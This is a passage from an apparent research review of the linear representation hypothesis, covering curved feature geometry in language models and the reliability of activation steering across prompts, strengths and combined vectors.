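Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, as gender and capitalisation can. They define a causal inner product, uᵀMv, which is zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts. Multiplying a reading direction by M gives the writing direction. They estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. In the example, if the two concepts vary independently with variance 1, the covariance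 matrix has rows (2,1) and (1,1). Its inverse has rows (1,−1) and (−1,2), which maps the reading direction (1,0) to the writing direction (1,−1).

The ordinary dot product between two word vectors has no special status, because training doesn't determine it. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves the predictions unchanged. This change of coordinates can alter the angle between two concept directions without affecting a probe's accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

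*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the directions for reading and writing a feature can even be almost perpendicular. For example, a model could write a feature along (1,10,0) and read it along (1,0,10). The dot product is 1, so the reading is exact, but the cosine similarity is only 0.01. If both vectors must have lengths near 1, a dot product of 1 requires them to point in nearly the same direction.

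### What the word-pair tests found

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, pairs of languages and how common a word is. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

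Park and colleagues estimated the French–Spanish direction from single words, but it also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. They also added increasing multiples of the gender vector to the model's representation of the prompt "Long live the". The top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", and at larger multiples "king" dropped out of the top five.

These results support constancy across word pairs, at least for simple contrasts at the model's output. Park and colleagues also found that most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is much weaker evidence because two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same perpendicular patterns practically everywhere, including where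 they should not occur. The overlap Park and colleagues found between related concepts, such as different verb forms, is more informative.

The theorems apply only to the last layer, where a fixed matrix turns the vector into word scores. Lee and colleagues object to using them to justify linear methods in the middle layers, and they regard it as an open problem why experiments usually find the clearest linear representations there.

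### Why training might produce fixed directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word must be royal but can be male or female. The network learns a vector for each context and each word, and predicts the next word from their dot products.

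Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept, such as gender, open. Suppose female words are four times as likely as male ones in all such contexts. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" each have a dot product of ln 4, or about 1.39, with every such context's vector. Any gap between the two differences must therefore be perpendicular to all of these context vectors.

This requires the strong assumption that the odds are the same in every open context. The second result avoids it by considering contexts that settle the gender, where the wrong word should have a probability of zero. That probability approaches zero only if the dot products keep growing, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of this problem, that gradient descent turns all the difference vectors towards one direction.

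In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with differences between French and Spanish words than with word differences for most other concepts, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. Training therefore plausibly favours fixed directions for two-valued concepts near the output. The argument doesn't establish how a concept with seven or 150 ordered values is encoded.

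How often a subject and an attribute occur together in the training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Merullo and colleagues in which linear relations tended to appear for frequent pairs, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and chief executives. A direction that works for familiar facts might therefore fail for obscure ones.

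### One direction, different meanings

In Othello, a concept's direction changes, but a fixed direction can also change in apparent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this as an "interpretability illusion" in 2021, after studying BERT, an early transformer language model. They found that individual neurons and linear combinations of activations could seem to encode one simple concept while actually encoding something far more complex. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, since each common text dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

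Suppose a direction's reading is d + m, where d is 1 if a sentence contains a date, m is 1 if it is about music, and each is otherwise 0. A researcher who examined only history articles that never mention music would label the direction "date", while one who examined only song reviews without dates would label it "music". Both labels would fit their own data perfectly.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing such hypotheses on several datasets, because results can vary widely between them. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies such as "king is to queen", but below 30% on a larger and more varied set. A researcher who derives a "refusal" direction from requests about weapons should likewise apply it unchanged to requests about medicine or fraud, and to harmless requests that mention weapons. Fitting a new direction to each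 set would not test whether the original direction is fixed.

### Accurate tangents around a circle

If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1,0) and each day 51.4 degrees further round, the point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ) and the tangent direction there is (−sin θ, cos θ). For a move of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) along the circle from any starting point, the tangent's prediction is off by only 0.005. Every local linear account is therefore very accurate for small moves.

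The tangent direction changes around the circle. It is (0,1) at Monday and (0,−1) halfway round, and its average over the whole circle is zero, so no single direction represents "later in the week". The vector from Monday to Tuesday, for example, is (−0.38, 0.78). If it represented "one day later" everywhere, adding it to Thursday would give Friday, 51 degrees further on, but it gives a point far outside the circle and 18 degrees back towards Wednesday.

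All seven days still lie in one plane. A fixed linear probe along (1,0) gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less than 0 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday. "One day later" is also a fixed linear map, because a single matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees works for every day. But if the days are numbered from 0 to 6, no linear probe can recover the number exactly, and the best one explains only 66% of its variance.

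### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in language models. They first defined a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle doesn't split into independent parts because each coordinate restricts the other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

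"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, it scored 1,000 groups on how well they fitted the definition of irreducibility. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. They then fitted a linear map from the activation on the day or month to a circle, moved the point to another day's or month's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much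 as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answers depended on the point's angle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but on the two sets of questions it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it to calculate.

### Tokens stored by size

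Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that departs further from fixed directions. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30.

The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions along shared directions but at different scales, the way a decimal number stores its digits. The number 3.4 stores a 3 and a 4 on one line, with the second digit scaled down by a factor of ten. No linear probe on that line can read the second digit, because changing the first digit moves the number much more. To read the second digit, one has to identify the first and subtract it. Changing the second digit is still easy, since adding 0.2 turns the 4 into a 6 whatever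 the first digit is.

Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of changing a stored token. Two searched for separate linear subspaces and replaced their contents with those from another sequence. One of these used a subspace for each token, and the other used a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third method added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled according to the token's position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence, averaged over five training runs.

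| Size of state vector | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the tokens. The search for subspaces succeeded on a small control network with a different design, which makes it less likely that the search missed any in the smallest networks. This is good evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about language models, because these were small networks on an artificial task and the larger ones did use separate subspaces. The scaled difference also worked on those larger networks, so its success alone doesn't rule out a linear code.

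### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released to the public, also contains a curved representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's activations.

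Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages, yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A probe can succeed without the count being encoded as a single direction, because position along one direction can track the count even as the curve twists through others, much as height tracks progress up a spiral staircase. Moving an activation along that direction alone would take it off the curve.

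An R² of 0.985 still leaves enough error to matter for this task. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters. In one of the paper's examples, a line that may hold 50 characters would reach 46 if the next word were "tin" and 51 if it were "aluminum", so an error of five could change the decision about whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension can't keep nearby counts distinct enough, while a separate dimension for every count would use too much space. A rippling curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

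Replacing the contents of the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count was enough to change when the model broke the line. In a separate test, removing the leading dimensions had a large effect on prediction only when the next token was a line break.

Local accounts can be combined in this case. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and usually two are active at once. Each neighbouring pair describes a short stretch of the curve almost linearly, and the ten features reconstruct the averages for all 150 counts closely, with slight kinks. Unlike the proxies in ExplainReduce, the features need no separate rule for assigning inputs, because their activations determine which stretch applies.

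### Does a weaker hypothesis survive?

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They propose that an activation is a sum

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers that depends on the input, and each Vᵢ is a fixed matrix that maps this list into its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The original hypothesis is the special case where every fᵢ is a single number.

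The weaker hypothesis could be trivial, since any seven points fit in six dimensions and any 150 points fit in 149. But the days of the week take up only two dimensions, and only six capture most of the variation in character counts, so these results do support it. It fails for the small recurrent networks, where tokens at different positions share the same subspace, so it is not trivially true.

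A global claim also requires the subspace to stay the same across contexts. Engels and colleagues have some evidence of this from Mistral 7B. They repeated the day intervention at layer 8 using the plane from their groups of autoencoder features instead of one fitted to the questions. The logit for the new day's answer exceeded the logit for the original answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane still gave an advantage of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. Both tests used the same form of question, so they don't show that the plane works for days of the week in general.

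In the line-breaking task, some attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. Their fixed weights rotate the curve representing one quantity to line up with the curve representing the other at a certain offset. The same rotation works along the curve, as the "one day later" matrix does on the circle. A global account in terms of weights can therefore hold even when representations are curved, as long as it describes whole subspaces instead of single directions.

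The weaker hypothesis doesn't justify measuring a direction at one value of a concept and using it at another. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that probe directions in Llama 3.2 rotated with the mean that the model's activations encoded, and that at least a two-dimensional set of probes was needed. A researcher who knows the subspace still has to learn the shape of the curve in it before predicting the effect of a large change.

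### How common curved features are

Several papers from 2026 find curved features in other models, but they differ on how much of a model's activity these features account for. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) studied ordered quantities such as bracket depth, indentation and table columns. Linear probes could read the quantity in every task and model. For bracket depth and table columns, one dimension accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers, even though the values lay on a curve. Treating these features as single directions may be accurate enough for some purposes.

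A more complicated example is a map of the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered it from the activations of most of the open models of around 100 billion parameters that they examined. On objects left out of the fit, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variance in all but one model, and the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They checked that the result wasn't a by-product of a flat map.

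*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls curved representations "ubiquitous" and shows that moving along them changes a model's answers smoothly. But its examples include weekdays, colours and temperatures, which we would expect to form curves. Lee and colleagues' table of published results is biased the other way in places, since many of its linear examples are contrasts such as positive and negative sentiment. Counting the papers on each side therefore can't establish what share of a model's features are curved.

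*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) searched one layer of Qwen 3.5 without choosing the concepts in advance. It found that much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. The result depended heavily on the method. Most units had very few dimensions when training penalised having many units active at once, but most used all the dimensions available to them without that penalty. Engels and colleagues had also searched without choosing concepts in advance and found few interpretable multidimensional features. They could not tell whether such features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their search.

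## Steering experiments across prompts, strengths and combinations

In a steering experiment, a researcher adds the same vector to a model's activations on many prompts and measures how its behaviour changes. This mainly tests whether local effects add up over inputs and distance. Adding several vectors at once also tests whether effects add up over components.

### One vector for every prompt

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Each pair might contain the same question x, followed by an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour or an answer y⁻ that doesn't. If a(x, y) is the activation on the answer at a chosen layer, the steering vector is

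v = average over pairs of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

The researcher then adds λv, with strength λ, to the residual stream at that layer. Let m be a score for the behaviour, and g(x) its gradient with respect to the activation on prompt x. For small λ, steering changes m by about λ g(x)·v.

Steering every prompt with the same vector v assumes that g(x)·v is positive on every prompt, and using the same strength assumes that g(x)·v is about the same size on every prompt. The formula for v contains activations but no gradients, so neither assumption follows from it. Both are global linear claims that experiments can test.

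### Prompts on which steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two options, usually labelled A and B, and one matched the behaviour. The score was the logit of the matching option minus the logit of the other. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to each input's scores. The slope was negative for some inputs in every dataset, and for almost half the inputs in several.

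In these tests, steering can succeed only if the later layers are nonlinear. The matching option is A on half of the prompts and B on the other half. If the later layers were exactly linear, adding v would change the logit of A minus the logit of B by the same amount on every prompt, so steering would help on one half and hurt on the other. For steering to help on both halves, the later layers have to turn v into a preference for A or B depending on the prompt, much as s multiplies x in the s·x example.

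Tan and colleagues balanced the answer labels when they made their steering vectors. On many datasets, a vector still worked better when the option matching the target behaviour had a particular label. The favoured label differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation in steering effect between inputs on some datasets and little on others.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

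In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a strength of 1, steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which all worked on average, with none clearly best. However, vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

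Nearly perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect. If the gradient of a behaviour's score is (1, 0, 0), then adding (0.3, 0.95, 0) or (0.3, 0, 0.95) raises the score by 0.3 to first order, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. A successful steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found *the* direction for a behaviour.

Steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and where activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along v. When the differences point different ways, their average can align poorly with each of them. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single vector is too simple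 to capture behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model. The differences could also point different ways because a dataset puts several behaviours under one label, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raise.

### Why the response to strength bends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which a fixed matrix turns the activation into logits. Steering with strength α then changes every logit in exact proportion to α. Probabilities respond differently:

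new p(z) ∝ old p(z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that don't.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%, and M is 2, 1 and 0. At α = 5, the first token reaches 94%. The second rises to 32% near α = 2.25, then falls to 6% by α = 5. A token's probability can therefore rise and then fall even if the logits are linear in α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens behave like the second one, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

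They also calculate how much steering harms the model's general performance. Their unsteered model fits its training data perfectly, so its average loss is at a minimum, and weak steering raises it in proportion to the square of the steering strength α. Where the benefit is proportional to α, halving α halves the benefit and reduces the increase in loss to a quarter.

In a real transformer, normalisation limits the effect of very strong steering. As α grows, αv dominates the residual stream, and dividing by the stream's length leaves only the direction of v. The logits approach fixed values, and the vector has the same effect everywhere only because the prompt no longer influences the output.

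Experiments on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy and depression, mostly agreed with this analysis. The concept's frequency in the output usually followed an S-shaped curve, except where the text became mostly punctuation. The loss rose quadratically at first and then levelled off.

### Measured dose-response curves

Other studies also find that steering is useful only within a limited range of strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20. Most traits peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) searched strengths from −2 to 2 and used the largest one at which performance was still rising. Steering also had less room to improve behaviours that a model already showed. For example, steering models to accept correction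 had little effect because they already did so most of the time.

When the response to steering is gradual, a researcher can calibrate the strength. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) chose the point at which a simulated player should switch its decision in a lottery or bargaining game. It tried a coarse grid of strengths, then repeatedly halved the promising interval until the player switched close to that point. This method works even if the response isn't linear, but each target needs a new calibration.

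Behaviour does not always change gradually as steering gets stronger. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits. Two strengthened steadily until the output collapsed. For a third, eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a different but stable behaviour. Steering the other two only suppressed the model's existing behaviour.

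How well a linear probe could read a trait didn't predict whether steering would work. Steering failed for risk calibration, where the probe's R² was 0.795, and succeeded for deference, where it was 0.737. The paper also argues that a vector's direction, not just its length, affects when output collapses. Its example is weak evidence for this, because the vector that caused collapse was 2.7 times as long as the one that didn't.

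The setting can also shift the whole curve of effect against steering strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents that use tools over several turns. Researchers often summarise such comparisons as the ratio of the two effects, but this ratio can depend on the steering strength. For example, if the effect at strength λ is 1/(1 + e^(m − λ)), with a midpoint m of 5 in chat and 6 for the agent, then the agent's effect is 38% of the chat effect at λ = 2 and 99% at λ = 10.

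In all five settings that Pinto could score, the same vector had a larger effect in the agent than in chat at some strengths and a smaller effect at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. It is more informative to compare the strengths needed to reach half the maximum effect. Llama needed 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Gemma-3-12B needed 38% less. A strength chosen in chat could therefore be too weak for one agent and too strong for another.

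### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, the right vector depends on the starting point. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, fit a curve γ(z) to the activations of image generators, where z is a position along the concept. A learned function e(x) estimates the position of activation x, and a step of size α adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

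For a straight path γ(z) = c + zw, the formula always gives αw, an ordinary steering vector. For the curved path γ(z) = (z, z²), a step of 1 adds (1, 1) when it starts at z = 0 but (1, 3) when it starts at z = 1.

They tested this on FLUX.1 image generators, using series of five attributes, such as hair ranging from straight to coily. They kept the starting noise the same within a series and changed only the words for the attribute. The activations for the three middle attributes lay well off the line between the first and last. Steering along that line often left the image unchanged and then made it jump to the last attribute, while steering along the curve produced the stages in between.

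On new images, the straight path left 62% of the variation in activation changes unexplained, and the curve still left 47%. The curve's advantage was largest where the path bent most. For hair, its predicted changes had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real ones, against 0.20 for the straight path. For human age, where the path is closer to a line, both methods reached the target. Butt and colleagues conclude that linearity is a local approximation, and these results support that conclusion for concepts with a natural order.

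### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply a similar idea to language models. They use polynomial kernel PCA, which represents activations with coordinates that can include squares and products of the original ones. They move in a straight line in these coordinates, which usually becomes a curved path when converted back to activations.

The paper measures how curved activations are by dividing the shortest distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance. Halfway round a circle, this ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. The ratios for four behaviours were often well above 1. But the formula takes the straight-line distance between compressed versions of the activations. If decompression doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface, so a high ratio doesn't establish curvature.

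In their experiment with artificial data, they set the curvature directly. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, for κ from 0.1 to 20, and mapped them into 512 dimensions. Below κ = 2, straight and curved steering did about equally well. Above about κ = 8, straight steering moved points far from the data, while curved steering kept them much closer.

The difference arises because a step of length 1 along a tangent ends 0.005 outside a sphere of radius 100, but 0.62 outside one of radius 0.5. The experiment shows that, because of curvature, adding a fixed vector can move points off the data. No language model processed the points, so it doesn't show that leaving the data changes behaviour.

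On Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering had the larger effect in 10 of 16 comparisons and the straight vector in five, with one tie. Which method had the larger effect often depended on the model. For willingness to accept correction, the straight vector raised the probability of the matching answer by 21 points in Llama and the curved method by 17. In Phi, the straight vector raised it by 2.1 points and the curved method by 93.4. For rudeness, the straight vector scored 85.7 on a 100-point scale in Llama and the curved method 26.1, while in Phi the straight vector scored 61 and the curved method 100.

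The straight vector changed very few of Phi's multiple-choice answers but had large effects on its open-ended writing. The vector's strength may have been wrong for the multiple-choice test. If so, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of following a curve.

Raval and colleagues also found that different clusters of activations had different best steering vectors, so a single vector was a compromise. This is good evidence that local directions vary across inputs. However, they showed this for Llama on willingness to accept correction, where the straight vector worked slightly better than the curved method.

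### Removing the directions with the most curvature

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure the curvature of a loss on the model's output as the steering vector v changes. The loss is the negative log probability of a target token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to v. They call the 15 directions with the most curvature "sharp" and subtract from v the part that lies in them.

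This part holds only about 1–5% of the squared length of v. Removing 5% leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.975, to the original. Even so, the cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 text-generation tests, which covered three models and three tasks. On one sentiment test with Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1. On refusals of harmful requests, the cleaned vectors mostly raised the refusal rate above the unsteered level, while the original vectors lowered it in two of the three models.

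The improvement is impressive, but the explanation for it is less secure. Azizi and colleagues argue that sharp directions backfire because their effect on the logits varies erratically between inputs. But the dominant part of the Hessian squares that effect before averaging, which removes its sign. Suppose one direction raises the logit difference between two equally likely answers by 3 per unit on every input, and another raises it by 3 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 3 on the rest. Both have a curvature of 3² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, although only the second is unreliable. The logits are exactly linear in both cases, and the curvature comes from converting them into log-probabilities.

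They report that steering along the sharp part alone backfired on 53–100% of inputs. As they define it, steering backfires if the unwanted token is more likely than the wanted one after steering, whatever the model preferred before. Random directions backfired on 60–86% of inputs in most settings, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were above that range. Directions with little curvature did better, but even at the best layer for each model and task, they backfired on at least half of the inputs in 6 of 12 cases.

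The reported fourfold median reduction in curvature is the largest curvature divided by the sixteenth largest, so it also doesn't measure the vectors themselves. Suppose these curvatures are 100 and 25, and a vector has 3% of its squared length in the first direction and 97% in the sixteenth. Its curvature is 3 + 24.25 = 27.25. Removing the part in the first direction lowers this to 25, a reduction of 8%.

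### Cause or accompaniment

Removing sharp directions is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation between curvature and failure. But it also removes everything else in those directions, including features of wording or format that happened to differ between the paired texts. The choice of directions matters, since in one setting removing high-variance directions instead of sharp ones made steering worse. A closer control would remove an equally large part of v that lies in directions with little curvature.

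If adding the same vector changes a logit by different amounts on different prompts, there must be some nonlinearity, but not necessarily along the steering path. In the s·x example, the output is linear in x for any fixed s, yet raising x lowers the output on half of the inputs.

A researcher could separate these explanations by calculating g(x)·v for every prompt on which steering backfires. If it is negative, the vector points the wrong way for that prompt even at tiny strengths. If it is positive and the effect reverses only as the strength grows, curvature along the path causes the reversal. Steering with both λ and −λ provides a similar check, because taking half the difference between the two scores cancels the second-order term and keeps the linear one.

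The case for curvature is strongest for large changes, such as moving from straight to coily hair. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues measured cases where steering at ordinary strengths had the opposite of the intended effect. Dependence on the prompt seems at least as likely as curvature to explain these cases. The effect of the option labels is a clear example of this dependence.

### Adding several vectors

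Suppose a researcher adds αu to make a model more formal and βv to make it more cheerful. As with changes to two components, the joint effect includes a cross term, which is αβ uᵀHv for a score with Hessian H. Making u and v perpendicular doesn't necessarily remove this term, because uᵀHv can be nonzero even when uᵀv = 0.

Whether two steering vectors appear to interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose each vector adds 2 to a token's logit relative to all the others, and the logit changes add exactly. If the token starts at 50%, either vector alone raises it to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The separate increases sum to 76 percentage points, but the joint increase is only 48. A researcher who compared only probabilities would find an interaction that is absent on the logit scale.

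When steering is strong, normalisation reduces the contribution each vector makes when combined with another. If u and v are perpendicular, equally long and much larger than the rest of the stream, each contributes about 71% as much to the normalised stream as it would alone. Doubling both strengths then barely changes the normalised stream.

Vectors with different names may also change the same underlying trait. The 35-billion-parameter model study's full title describes the five traits it covers as "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". If two vectors nearly coincide, adding both is like doubling the strength of one, which could push the model past the point where its output collapses.

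Steering for one concept can also change others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues expect concepts whose representations overlap with the target's to shift with it, while those with nearly perpendicular representations may stay the same. A researcher testing two steering vectors together would therefore need to measure both intended behaviours and some unrelated ones, with each vector alone and with both. Raval and colleagues cite K-Steering, a 2025 method that controls several attributes using the gradients of a nonlinear classifier. Its directions can change with the activation, so it doesn't rely on the effects of fixed vectors being additive.

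### Useful directions drift during training

A direction that works on a finished model may stop working after more training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied this in weight space, where each direction is a combination of changes to the model's parameters. They trained a small transformer on a mixture of four digit-sequence tasks, then on one task until it lost another, then on the mixture again for up to 100 steps to recover the lost task.

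At any moment, the gradients for a task lay mostly in a subspace of a few dimensions. But the overlap between the starting subspace and the current one fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. With recovery confined to the starting subspace, the model got 10% of answers exactly right, compared with 30% for unrestricted training.

Curvature alone can cause such a drift. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, each training step with learning rate η changes the gradient to

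new g = (I − ηH) × old g

Suppose H has curvatures of 5 and 0.5 along two axes, η is 0.1 and the gradient starts at (1, 1). Each step multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 0.95. After ten steps the gradient is about (0.001, 0.6), so it has turned by almost 45 degrees even though the task hasn't changed.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also fine-tuned small added matrices in DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. The first 10 of 50 recovery steps spanned a subspace that contained about 77% of the total change in weights. The task's gradient subspace at the start of recovery contained about 15%, and the one from before the model lost the task contained less than 2%. The first steps are therefore much more useful than the old directions for locating the weight change, but they are known only after recovery has begun.

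These results also complicate the use of task vectors, which are the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers add these vectors together to combine skills. If learning one task changes which directions are useful for another, two updates calculated from the same starting model may not work when added.

The effects of weight changes were approximately linear only when the changes were small. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect of a random change was closest to linear when each parameter typically changed by about 0.0001. Larger random changes mostly damaged the model. On ARC-Easy, one of the three question-answering tasks, curvature outweighed the linear part of the effect at every size tested.

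One experiment compared a weight update with steering by measuring how a single gradient step on true and false statements shifted the same model's activations. At late layers, the shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with an ordinary steering vector for truth, and adding it to the activations had a similar effect to adding the steering vector. The two directions are therefore related, but still about 55 degrees apart. The experiment didn't measure how fast steering vectors drift, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model should test its old vectors again before relying on them.
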